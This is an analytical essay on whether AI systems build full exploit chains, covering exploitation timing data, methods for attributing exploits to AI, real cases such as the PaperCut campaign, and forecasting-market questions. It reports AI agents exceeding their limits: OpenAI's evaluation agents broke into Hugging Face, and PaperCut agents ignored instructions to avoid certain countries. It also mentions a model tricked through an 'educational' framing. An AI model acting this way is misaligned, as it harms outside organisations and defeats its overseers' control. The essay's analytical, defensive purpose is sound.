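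Attackers have also moved towards internet-facing devices and servers, which they can attack without waiting for someone to open a web page. According to Help Net Security, the three flaws that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were all zero-days in internet-facing business servers. This shift can lead to earlier exploitation even if nobody has become better at writing exploits.

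AI may also have contributed to the fall, but it can't have been the original cause because, as ControlPlane observes, the fall began before language models were widely used. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, treats the fall in the Clock's data as real but says the data can't prove AI caused it.

### Most of these attacks need only one bug

A single flaw in a business server can be enough for an attacker who only wants control of the server's application, because there is no browser sandbox to get through first. Of the three most exploited flaws in Mandiant's investigations, one let attackers upload files to an SAP server and another let them run code on an Oracle server, both without logging in. The third, in Microsoft SharePoint, could be combined with a second flaw.

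Rapid7 finds that attackers favour flaws they can exploit repeatedly and without logging in. In Garrity's sample, 35 of the 159 flaws were in systems for managing websites and 29 were in devices at the edge of a network. Relatively few were in browsers and desktop applications. The average time from disclosure to exploitation across these flaws therefore mostly measures how fast attackers use the easier ones.

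Two flaws from 2023 show how much the difficulty of an attack affects the time to exploitation. Attackers quickly exploited a simple flaw in a WordPress payment plugin once an exploit was available. They took much longer to exploit a flaw in Fortinet's network software, despite immediate publicity and public exploit code. Google's analysts attributed the delay partly to the standard protections attackers had to overcome on Fortinet's systems. A full chain against a browser has to get through even more barriers, so it could remain slow to build while the average time to exploitation across all flaws falls.

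Catalogues also list flaws one at a time, so a chain like Calif's would appear as five separate entries, with no time to exploit for the chain as a whole. A zero-day exploit built with AI, like the one Google believes it has found, would add one negative number to the average, just as a hand-built one would.

### A 2026 study that tries to isolate AI's effect

Mosk's study, published in November 2026, comes closest to separating AI's contribution from everything else. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's terms barred Chinese firms, so Mosk used them as the main comparison group and calculated

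effect of access = change at firms with access − change at Chinese firms

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general increase in published vulnerabilities. Mosk looked at exploitation within periods of one, two and three months, and included a flaw only if that whole period had passed.

The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. The share of their flaws exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points from 1.4%, or about two thirds. But the number of exploited flaws did not change detectably when Mosk compared these firms with 26 large firms outside China, so the share fell mainly because the total grew. The counts are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks, and Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive because only 13 firms had access.

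The study measures what happened when defenders got a strong model, not whether AI helps attackers build exploits. Attackers did not have access to Mythos Preview. They could use public models, but if those sped up attacks on both groups equally, the subtraction would remove that effect too. The result is therefore compatible with AI helping attackers everywhere, but it is evidence against the narrower worry that a large increase in AI-found flaws would immediately lead to a matching increase in attacks.

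Mosk also found that public exploit code kept pace with disclosures. Compared with the 26 large firms, the number of flaws with such code rose by about two thirds, while exploitation did not rise detectably. A series that uses the release of public exploit code as its end date could therefore show a surge even if exploitation had not increased.

Joos (2026) reports that VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws from the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery. Of these, 14 (1.3%) had confirmed exploitation, which is close to the rate for all flaws. People could also mistake this count for a measure of AI's effect on attackers, but it covers how the flaws were found, not who or what wrote the exploits.

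### The version that would be informative about chains

A much more informative figure would cover only n-day chains against browsers and phones. It would include a chain only if attackers used it after the vendor released a fix, before most users had installed that fix, and while no exploit code for the chain's bugs was public.

Each condition rules out an easier explanation. Limiting the figure to chains against browsers and phones leaves out attacks that need only one bug. Requiring n-days fixes the starting point, because the patch gives every attacker the same information on the same day. Exploit code must not already be public, or attackers could copy it. The limit on installation matters because a chain that works only on badly outdated systems, as Hacktron's did, is weaker evidence of how quickly someone can attack ordinary users.

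The clock should start when the fix for the last bug in the chain first becomes public, whether in the source code or in a release, and stop at the first directly observed attack. The publisher should count chains within a fixed period, such as 30 days, and report how many relevant fixes came out, so that fixes with no known attack are counted too. The publisher should also state which bugs attackers used together and which boundaries they crossed.

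If attackers went from rarely building such chains within 30 days to doing so regularly, exploit development would almost certainly have become faster or more common. AI would be a plausible cause, especially since models in *ExploitBench* also start from a patch. But more or better-funded human teams could produce the same change, so investigators would still need evidence that AI was involved in individual cases. A low count would be harder to interpret, because attackers with good zero-days have little need for n-day chains and many attacks on phones may go unnoticed.

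No published series appears to meet these conditions. Among flaws from the period after Project Glasswing launched, Mosk found only five that attackers first exploited within the 90 days after disclosure, too few to estimate a typical time. Those five are drawn from all the participating firms' products, and Mosk does not separate browsers and phones or identify chains. Decoy servers can't supply the missing data because they can't record an attack that begins when someone opens a web page on a phone.

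Browser and phone makers are better placed to collect this evidence because some of their security teams look for attacks on their products, but the evidence would accumulate slowly. According to Mosk's figures, between January 2024 and March 2026 attackers first exploited about 42 of the participating firms' flaws in the 90 days after publication. That is fewer than two a month across everything those firms make, before excluding servers, single-bug attacks and flaws with public exploit code.

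## Deciding whether AI built an exploit found in real attacks

Investigators have attributed at least one multi-bug chain used in real attacks to AI. In August and September 2026, an attacker used AI agents to build and run an exploit for two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printing, and broke into at least 440 systems. Both flaws were already public, and neither of the two detailed analyses mentions a sandbox. The case shows that attackers now use AI to build chains, but it is weak evidence that they can build one that works against a modern browser or phone.

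Attributing AI involvement means judging from evidence that an AI model did a stated part of the work on an exploit. The model might have found the bug, written the exploit, chained several exploits together, run the attack or only tidied the code. People often report evidence for one of these as evidence for all of them.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

The table runs from the strongest kind of evidence to the weakest.

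| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs from whoever ran the model | Which steps the model took and what people contributed | Very little, unless someone edited the logs |
| Agent files recovered from an attacker | What the agent worked on, and often whether the attack succeeded | Work that left no file, and errors in the agent's own notes |
| An AI provider's account logs | What a user asked for and what the model produced | What the user did with other models or by hand |
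| Model calls inside malware | That the malware uses a model while it runs | Who or what wrote the malware |
| Traces in the code | That a model probably wrote or edited some of the text | Who found the bug, and how much of the exploit a person wrote |
| An attacker's admission | Little without files to support it | Whether the attacker is boasting or hiding something |

Complete logs can make AI authorship certain. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. In August, after an investigation, the research organisation METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Investigators didn't have to infer AI involvement from coding style, because OpenAI had records of the agents'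 work. But the attack came from a company's own test that went wrong, so it isn't evidence about what criminals or governments do.

Investigators of ordinary attacks rarely have such records. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* ranks providers' logs first overall, but files recovered from the attacker can be better evidence of who or what built a particular exploit, because they may also cover the testing and the attack itself. A provider can't see work the attacker does with another company's model.

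Admissions come last because attackers have reasons to lie about AI's role. They gain by exaggerating it if they are selling an AI hacking tool, or by hiding AI's help if they are selling their own skills. Notes that an attacker wrote for private use are more credible than a public boast.

### Google's case of May 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to attack many systems at once with a zero-day. Their exploit, a Python script, bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. Google reported the flaw to the vendor and believes it may have stopped the attack before it began. The report's summary says the criminals were "using" the exploit, but the details describe only a plan, so it is unclear whether anyone used it in a real attack.

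The exploit relied on a single logic flaw, a mistake in the tool's rules about whom to trust, rather than a chain of flaws. It bypassed only the second of two checks, so the criminals still needed another way to get a valid username and password.

Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model to help find the flaw and write the exploit. It did not think the model was its own, Gemini, so Google's account logs were unlikely to help. The published evidence comes from the script itself, which had many tutorial-style comments, detailed help menus, textbook formatting, and an invented score on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of a flaw.

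The invented score is probably the strongest of these signs. The flaw was still unpublished, so there was no official score to copy, and a criminal has little reason to make one up for a private tool. Models often add plausible details that nobody asked for. The formatting is weaker evidence because many programmers write tidy Python.

SecurityWeek's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* calls the exploit "AI-generated" in its headline, though Google claimed only that AI had supported the work. The article also quotes Google as having high confidence that the criminals "likely leveraged" a model, which is more cautious than the wording on Google's page, where "likely" does not appear.

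### Whether code style can show who found the bug

The script's style supports Google's claim that a model helped write the exploit, but not its claim that a model helped find the flaw. A criminal could have found the flaw by reading the tool's source code, described it to a model and asked for a script. That script would have the same comments, the same formatting and perhaps the same invented score as one written by a model that had found the flaw itself. A criminal who wrote a rough exploit by hand and asked a model to clean it up could also produce a similar script.

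Google Threat Intelligence Group makes a different argument about the discovery, based on the type of flaw. Traditional automated tools look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, so they tend to miss code that runs correctly but trusts someone it shouldn't. Google says language models are better at finding such mistakes because they can compare what the developer intended with what the code does.

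This is a reasonable argument that a traditional tool did not find the flaw. It is a much weaker argument that a person did not, since human reviewers also find logic flaws by reading code and working out what the developer meant. Google acknowledges that models struggle with complicated authorisation rules in business software, so the case that a model found this flaw depends on how simple it was.

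The published evidence therefore makes it likely that a model wrote or edited the script, but only weakly supports the claim that a model found the bug. Google may have more evidence, because it introduces the script's features as examples, but outsiders can't give much weight to evidence they haven't seen. An announcement that gave a separate confidence level for each claim would be easier to judge.

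### Darktrace's sample and the accuracy of detectors

The security company Darktrace made a stronger claim on similar evidence. Bill and Jones (2026), in *AI/LLM-Generated Malware Used to Exploit React2Shell*, describe a Python script that an attacker installed on one of Darktrace's decoy systems. The script was designed to break into other machines through React2Shell, a single, already public flaw, and use them to mine cryptocurrency. The attacker had infected 91 machines and earned about £5.

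Bill and Jones call the script "fully AI-generated". They point to its thorough comments, including a statement that it was for educational or research purposes only. They take that statement as a sign that the attacker tricked a model into helping by presenting the request as educational. They also ran parts of the script through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text, and it indicated that a model probably wrote them.

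The evidence supports the claim that AI helped write the script, but not that AI wrote it fully. A comment in the script labels one function as the actual exploit and warns against modifying it. One plausible explanation is that the attacker already had a working exploit, perhaps a public one, and asked a model to build the rest of the script around it. In that case the model would have written most of the code but not the exploit. Bill and Jones also conclude that a single session with a model was enough to produce the script, but they had no record of the session.

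They don't report how often GPTZero is wrong about exploit code, and Google gives no error rate for its own reading of the May script. Even a fairly accurate detector can mislead if few of the scripts it examines come from a model. Suppose a hypothetical detector flags 90% of AI-written scripts and 10% of human-written ones. Among 1,000 scripts, it would give these results.

| AI-written scripts | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
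|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |

The same detector's flags are right about four times in five in the first case and only one time in three in the second. To judge a report that a detector flagged an exploit, a reader needs to know the detector's error rates on similar code and roughly how common AI-written exploits are.

Measuring those error rates would require a collection of exploits whose authorship is known. The published *ExploitBench* transcripts could supply some AI-written examples, and exploits from before language models could supply human-written ones. The collection would also need exploits that a person wrote and a model edited. A detector is most likely to mislead on these because neither "AI" nor "human" describes them accurately.

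Some traces are more convincing than general coding style. Google Threat Intelligence Group found comments in CANFAIL, malware used against Ukrainian organisations, that pointed out which blocks of code did nothing. Those blocks were probably there to disguise the malware. A person would be unlikely to label them, but a model asked for filler code might well do so. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote those blocks, but they don't show that a model wrote an exploit.

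Knowing that AI wrote an exploit also doesn't establish that it works. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits for them appeared online and did not work. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google complained about this kind of exploit, which models write and people pass on as genuine. An investigator who finds AI-written exploit code on an attacker's machine still has to test it.

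### What AI providers can see

Investigators with access to an AI provider's logs can mostly avoid guessing from an exploit's style whether AI built it. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that APT45, a North Korean state group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts asking a model to analyse known flaws and check exploits for those flaws. Google believes this gave the group a larger collection of exploits than it could practically have managed without AI.

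The prompts are strong evidence of what APT45 was trying to do, but weaker evidence about the exploits it ended up with, because Google doesn't report how many worked or whether the group used them against anyone. The flaws all had CVE numbers, so they were n-days or older, and Google doesn't describe APT45 combining them. UNC2814, a Chinese group, used similar prompts to have a model act as a security expert and look for flaws in routers. Those prompts show that the group was interested in finding new bugs, but not whether it found any.

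*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a much larger analysis published by Anthropic, covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Of these accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others in the victim's network.

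We can learn little about exploit chains from these figures, because ATT&CK sorts activity by technique, so a script that uses one flaw and an exploit that combines five can end up in the same category. Guru and colleagues list escape from containers, which are restricted environments for running programs, among the techniques that are relatively uncommon in their data. That is about as close as the analysis comes to sandbox escapes, and it suggests that attackers did not often ask Claude for help with them.

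The accounts are also not a random sample. Anthropic chose them because it had enough detail to classify their activity, which may favour careless or prolific users. The share it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed. All of this evidence comes from models that were generally available, so it can't show what attackers would do with a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

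The best-known case in the analysis is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the group behind an espionage campaign it reported in November 2025. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to open-source hacking tools, and the agent ran the tools itself and decided what to do next. Because the agent ran on Anthropic's model, the company could see much more than it would have if the group had only asked for advice.

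GTG-1002 is therefore strong evidence that a model carried out large parts of a real operation, but not that it built an exploit chain. When Guru and colleagues write that the agent chained things together, they mean stages of an attack, as in the AI Security Institute's simulations. The agent used existing tools, and the analysis does not describe it combining several flaws into a new exploit.

A provider can also correctly identify that its model wrote an exploit but misidentify who used the model. In 2026, Mandiant investigated several cases in which attackers broke into a company's cloud account and used its access to AI models. Help Net Security reports that criminals resell such access through underground shops. If someone used this access to write an exploit, the provider's logs would link the work to the victim's account.

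Outsiders have to take most of this on trust because Anthropic anonymised its data and published totals rather than the conversation logs, which may be excellent evidence. The company has an interest in appearing vigilant, but also some interest in not exaggerating how useful its product is to criminals.

### Malware that calls a model

Some malware contacts an AI model while running. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program first identified by the security company ESET, sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives instructions for where to tap or swipe. Google Threat Intelligence Group found the prompt and the model's name inside the program.

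This is nearly conclusive evidence that PROMPTSPY was built to use AI, and an investigator can confirm it without the attacker's cooperation. But it doesn't show who wrote the program. A person could have written every line by hand, including the part that contacts Gemini. The model also doesn't need to write an exploit to operate a phone's screen. Headlines about "AI-powered malware" usually concern what the malware does after it is installed, whereas a full exploit chain is one way of installing it.

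Traces of hacking tools built around AI agents are similarly limited evidence. According to Help Net Security, attackers have been using several open-source tools of this kind, and the FBI warned about one called ARTEX in November 2026. The tools leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code, which show that an agent was probably involved. But Google's analysts describe the tools as able to find and exploit simple vulnerabilities, which is much easier than escaping a browser.

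### How attribution can fail in both directions

An investigator can mistakenly credit AI with an exploit that a person built, because the person may have asked a model only to add comments, translate them or turn a rough script into a polished tool. If a criminal downloads an AI-written exploit that a researcher published, the code will also have traces of AI, even if the criminal has never used a model.

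With skilled attackers, investigators probably make the opposite mistake more often and miss AI's involvement. Anyone can delete comments or ask a model not to write them. Comments also disappear when a programmer compiles source code into a finished program, which is often all that investigators recover. An attacker who can build a browser chain is likely to know this, and may never reveal the source code.

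Providers' logs don't cover open-weight models that attackers run on their own machines. Even when a company hosts the model, investigators in another country may not be able to get its logs. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against organisations in Asia. American providers' logs would not normally cover that activity.

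Known cases are therefore likely to overrepresent careless attackers, and an AI-built chain may never be publicly attributed. Totals can't fill this gap, because they don't identify what built any particular exploit. This limit applies to Google's yearly count and to the monthly figures in TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, which gives Google's count of zero-day exploits as at least 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August.

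### The server with exploit_agent on it

The two best-documented cases of 2026 were both discovered because attackers left a server open to the internet. In November, Google reported finding one such server, which hosted a system called exploit_agent that was connected to several AI models, some running locally. The system was designed to examine popular web applications when their makers released a patch, identify the flaw, write an exploit and launch it. Help Net Security quotes Google as saying that attackers had automated this work "without a human in the loop for the first time".

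Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*) that this was the first case the company had identified in which an attacker used models to automate everything from finding a vulnerability to breaking into organisations with it. The evidence goes well beyond the May case, where Google had a finished script and had to infer how someone made it, because here Google had the system the attacker used. One file described the attacker's access keys for the models as being "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". This is a kind of admission, and it is fairly credible because the attacker had no apparent reason to expect anyone else to read the file.

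The server also held stolen data, but this doesn't prove that exploit_agent obtained it, because the server had other tools too, including scripts for guessing passwords. Vanderlee's statement implies that Google had better evidence, and records of individual attacks would let others confirm it. Craig Costello, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, more cautiously described a system "set up to go from a published security fix to an attempted break-in".

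"Finding a vulnerability" also has a narrow meaning here, because exploit_agent started from patches and so worked on n-days. No account of the case mentions an exploit that combined several flaws.

### The PaperCut chain

On 27 August 2026, the maker of PaperCut warned that attackers were exploiting its software. The attacks turned out to use two flaws, which Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* describes as a single exploit chain. One let an attacker get past the login, and the other let them run commands on the server.

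GreyNoise, a company that watches for attacks using a network of sensors, had been tracking another attacker's server since July. On 31 August, four days after the warning, the attacker downloaded PaperCut's announcement and both the patched and unpatched versions of the software. Just under four hours later, the attacker was running commands on a victim's system in Australia. By 2 September, the campaign had reached at least 440 systems belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

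GreyNoise attributes the development, testing and use of the exploits to a person working with AI. The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex, a scaffold for coding agents, but used a DeepSeek model. The name of a tool is therefore not enough to attribute the work. Someone who saw "Codex" in the files might assume that an OpenAI model had written the exploit and that OpenAI could confirm it from its logs.

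The security company Blackpoint Cyber found the same server independently while investigating an attack on a PaperCut system. Its write-up, *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, describes an open directory containing several versions of the exploit, lists of targets, and an agent's notes on what it had done and what to try next. One note sorted 291 failed targets by the reason for the failure. Because the files record failures as well as successes, they are more informative than many of the developers' own demonstrations.

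However, the notes are partly the agent's own summaries rather than a complete transcript, so they could omit things or be mistaken. An attacker could in principle plant false files, although inventing days of consistent notes and failed attempts would be a lot of work for little benefit. GreyNoise's sensors and Blackpoint's investigation provide evidence from outside the server that the attacks were real.

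The files show a person was still involved. At one point the attacker received a request for permission to continue. Blackpoint also found notes about material "requested by user" and a long scan that the user had interrupted. But the agents did not always follow the attacker's instructions to avoid 28 countries, including China and Kazakhstan, and GreyNoise found victims in both. This suggests supervision was loose, though GreyNoise doesn't know why the agents ignored the list.

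It is unclear how much of the chain the AI invented. SecurityWeek's *PaperCut Exploitation Escalates to Active Intrusions* reports that other attackers had combined the two flaws before a fix existed, and it does not mention AI in connection with those first attacks. The later attacker's project began with a search for public exploits, so the agents may have had examples to work from. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that AI mainly reduced the human effort and did not produce a new technique.

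Whether this counts as a full exploit chain depends on the attacker's goal. If the goal was to run commands on the PaperCut server, starting from the internet without a password, the two flaws cross every boundary. They often gave the attacker control of the whole machine as well, because PaperCut runs with the highest privileges on Windows by default. Taking control of the victim's entire network required further steps, and GreyNoise saw the attacker get that far at only 12 organisations, about 3% of those it identified.

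By this definition, attackers have used a full exploit chain that AI helped to build, and the evidence for the AI's part is good. The chain was still much easier to build than one against a browser. The agents knew which software to examine and had the patch, and exploiting the two flaws was enough to gain high privileges on the server. Calif's Chrome chain needed five newly found bugs and still did not gain control of the machine.

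The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) and the articles in TechRadar and Information Age all describe the same campaign, so they are not separate cases. TechRadar is more cautious than GreyNoise, writing that the attacker "likely" used AI to build and test the exploits. GreyNoise and Blackpoint analyzed the campaign separately, but both examined the same attacker and largely the same server.

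Other real attacks with good evidence of AI involvement don't add a second chain. ITPro describes an attacker who gave an agent written instructions and collected thousands of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours, but credential theft on that scale doesn't require an exploit chain. Google's May exploit and Darktrace's sample each used one flaw. No published account of these cases, including APT45, GTG-1002 and exploit_agent, describes an AI-built chain that escaped a browser or phone sandbox in a real attack.

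## Writing and reading forecast questions that can be resolved

Metaculus and Polymarket, two of the best-known forecasting sites, don't appear to have a question about a full exploit chain, though a small one would be easy to miss. Their existing questions cover related events, such as a bug credited to an AI agent or an attack that someone calls "AI-powered". A 90% forecast on one of these questions can be reasonable and still provide almost no evidence about whether AI can build full chains.

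### How an event becomes a question

On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a fixed amount if the answer is yes. If a share that pays $1 costs 90 cents, traders as a group treat a yes as about 90% likely. Other platforms ask people for their probabilities and combine them. Either way, someone has to write the resolution criteria, which are the rules for settling the question as yes or no, and someone has to judge whether events met them.

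Forecasters do well by predicting what the judge will decide, so the probability is really

P(yes) = P(event) × P(yes if it happens) + P(no event) × P(yes if it doesn't)

Suppose forecasters think AI has a 30% chance of building a full exploit chain this year. They see a 40% chance that the builder will publish enough proof if a chain is built, and a 5% chance that the judge will accept a false claim if none is. The chance that the question resolves yes is then 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 15.5%, about half the probability they give the event itself. Looser criteria could push the forecast above 30%.

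Even a word like "suit", which is much easier to define than "autonomous", can cause a dispute over how a question resolves. In 2025, a Polymarket question asked whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July. A complaint about the outcome, *The Fraudulent Resolution of the Polymarket “Zelenskyy Suit” Market*, quotes the rules, which left "suit" undefined and relied on "a consensus of credible reporting". Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* collects past decisions that help with such cases, but warns that interpretations may change. The law firm Steptoe advises operators to define key terms before trading begins, and its *It's Not on the House* points out that the losing side has every reason to complain when a lot of money depends on an undefined term.

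### The market on a bug credited to AI

Manifold's market on whether an AI agent would be credited with finding a new vulnerability stood at 90% on 19 April 2026. Its rules are fairly careful about the AI's role, excluding deliberately vulnerable practice software, scanners that don't reason and cases where the AI only assisted a person. But a single bug is enough for the market to resolve yes, even if nobody exploits it.

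The event had arguably happened before then. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes the security company Aisle, which says its AI system discovered all twelve zero-days announced on 27 January by OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. All twelve had CVE numbers. If Aisle's account is right, the remaining 10% probably reflected doubt about how the market's creator would rule more than doubt about what AI can do.

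The creator, who at first put the chance at about 55%, said the question was more about attribution norms than capability. The original text required that a CVE report credit the agent. In February, the creator clarified that a blog post or paper documenting the agent's work would be enough, even if a person filed the report, so prices from before and after that clarification apply to slightly different questions.

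Only 17 traders set the market's price, and a single purchase accounted for 213 of the 920 units of Manifold's play money traded.

### RAND's question on a state attack

The think tank RAND ran a forecasting platform that has since closed. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered disruption to critical infrastructure in the G20 countries before 1 July 2026. The final forecast from its 67 forecasters was 4%, and the question resolved no.

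Under the criteria, a credible report that called the attack "AI-powered" was enough to show that AI had played a substantial part, and phishing emails written by a model could count. The attack also had to come from a state-linked group and disrupt operations, for example through an outage of at least two hours. A power cut that began with an AI-written email could therefore have resolved the question as yes, even if the attackers used no exploit. The answer would still have been no if a spy agency had used an AI-built browser exploit chain for months without disrupting anything.

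The zero-day that Google linked to AI in May 2026 fell within the question's period but couldn't count, because criminals had planned the attack and no disruption followed.

Requiring several conditions at once also makes a low forecast hard to interpret. To take invented numbers, if there was a 95% chance that some state would use AI substantially in an attack on infrastructure, a 40% chance that an acceptable source would then attribute the attack, and a 10% chance that an attributed attack would cause enough disruption, the chance of meeting all three conditions would be 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.10, or about 4%. The crowd's 4% is therefore compatible with near certainty that states use AI to attack. The crowd's forecast is also only weak evidence of forecasting skill, because it was the last one before the deadline, when little time remained for anything to happen.

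### The market on Mythos-level capability

Traders in Manifold's *Stephen Casper* market, named after an AI safety researcher, are betting on whether a system with cyber capabilities comparable to Mythos will be widely available by the end of 2026. The market stood at 90% on 17 June. Its AI-written description calls Mythos a "capability-demonstration project or system", which suggests the AI had little information about the subject.

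The rules compare systems with what Mythos had demonstrated by April 2026, but the demonstration most relevant to exploit chains, the four-bug browser exploit reported by Carlini and colleagues, was unpublished. The rules leave the comparison to experts, benchmarks or "industry consensus", or to the "preponderance of evidence" if there is no consensus, but they don't specify who makes the judgment in either case.

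Benchmarks can't resolve the question until someone chooses which ones count. Epoch AI noted in June that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, despite the gap between them in exploit development. By those benchmarks, a system comparable to Mythos Preview was already available when people were betting on whether one would arrive.

The market's rules are just as ambiguous about availability. On 9 June, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was releasing Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Because of Fable 5's safeguards, the public got the model without the capability that the market is about. The US government later ordered all access to both models suspended, and it is unclear from the rules whether a system that people could use only briefly would count.

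### Testing Anthropic's availability forecast

On 22 May 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic predicted that "Mythos-level models will become widely available in the next 6-12 months". Taken literally, that means between 22 November 2026 and 22 May 2027. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also gave a range of 6 to 12 months, but for "many other AI companies" having such models. Either event could happen without the other, because those companies might not release their models, and Anthropic could release its own before any of them catch up.

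Anthropic also had some control over whether the May version came true. Six days after that forecast, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that the company was planning its own wide release. A fair test should therefore exclude Anthropic's models.

The best candidate from another company is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in August. On 29 September, Anthropic announced in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". That was just over four months after the May forecast, so by this account the event came early.

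*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on *ExploitBench* and Mythos Preview in 56. On an internal Anthropic test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's flow in 4%. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) gives 6% for Mythos Preview on the same test and zero for two other Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With so few tasks, the gap between 4% and 6% could easily be due to chance.

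GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits for known browser-engine bugs, but probably behind it on cyber tasks in general. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's combined cyber index, with a score that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Six or seven months before August is January or February, and Anthropic didn't announce Mythos Preview until April.

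The May forecast came true early if "Mythos-level" refers to those exploit tests and one freely available model is enough. The June forecast is still unproven, because one Chinese company and OpenAI are too few to count as "many". The strongest models also remain restricted. In November, The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI had released the model only to a small group of vetted customers.

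Anthropic made the forecast, ran the comparison and announced the result, and a dangerous open model from a rival supports its case for restricting access. Fasano and colleagues quote a separate assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capability. That ranking is useful outside evidence, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview.

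### When "no" only means that nothing was published

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) calls disclosed vulnerabilities a "lagging indicator" of what AI can do, because they are usually published after a wait of up to 90 days. By 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious bugs to the software's maintainers, but only 65 had public advisories. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* compares the 60–65 public CVEs credited to AI with more than 3,200 findings that AI companies and projects said they had not yet disclosed. The second figure is self-reported, but even if most of those findings were wrong, the public record would still be far behind.

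If a question closes on 31 December and requires public details, a bug reported after 2 October can miss the deadline because of the 90-day disclosure rule alone. A chain can take longer to publish because its finder may wait until the vendor has fixed every bug in it.

Bug counts can also cause a forecast question to resolve as a misleading yes. The Indian Express reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious Firefox flaws and helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Those totals would be enough to resolve almost any question about AI finding or exploiting bugs as yes, but they don't show that any of the exploits formed a chain from a web page to control of a computer.

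### Clear questions that few people trade

Some questions avoid most of these faults. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* concerned a benchmark of 40 hacking tasks, divided the possible scores into bands and named the website AI Digest as its source. It attracted only seven traders. The result would also have been weak evidence about exploit chains, for the same reasons as other benchmark scores.

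Manifold's *Will GPT-5.3-Codex (or successor) independently fix a critical security vulnerability* counted a fix as independent only if the model detected the flaw without outside reports, wrote the fix without human direction and checked that it worked. But the flaw also had to be in the model's own code or training infrastructure, so OpenAI was probably the only organisation that could confirm a yes. The market had five traders and stood at 10% in February 2026.

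The closest Polymarket question, *Another crypto hack over $100M by ___?*, is about theft. It has a clear threshold and a named source, a public leaderboard of hacks. At one point its price implied a 78% chance of such a hack by 31 December, based on $246 of trading for that date. But the question has no condition about AI, and thieves can steal cryptocurrency with a stolen password, so it could resolve yes without AI or an exploit chain. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) mentions a major security incident at the exchange Binance in late October, but adds that the industry's long history of hacks makes it a poor indicator of new harm from AI.

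### A model question in full

The following question tests whether AI can build a full chain autonomously.

Will judges confirm by 30 June 2028 that an AI system built a full exploit chain against Google Chrome on Windows 11 during 2027, without humans doing any of the exploit work?

1. Target and goal: The attack starts when a user opens a web page, and the user does nothing else. In one uninterrupted run, the exploit must start a program chosen by the judges, outside all of Chrome's sandboxes and with at least the logged-in user's privileges.
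2. Version: Chrome and Windows must be the newest stable releases on the day the attack first succeeds. No bug in the chain may be public before then, and a visible fix in Chrome's source code counts as public.
3. Defences: Every protection that is on by default stays on. Test builds and special settings don't count.
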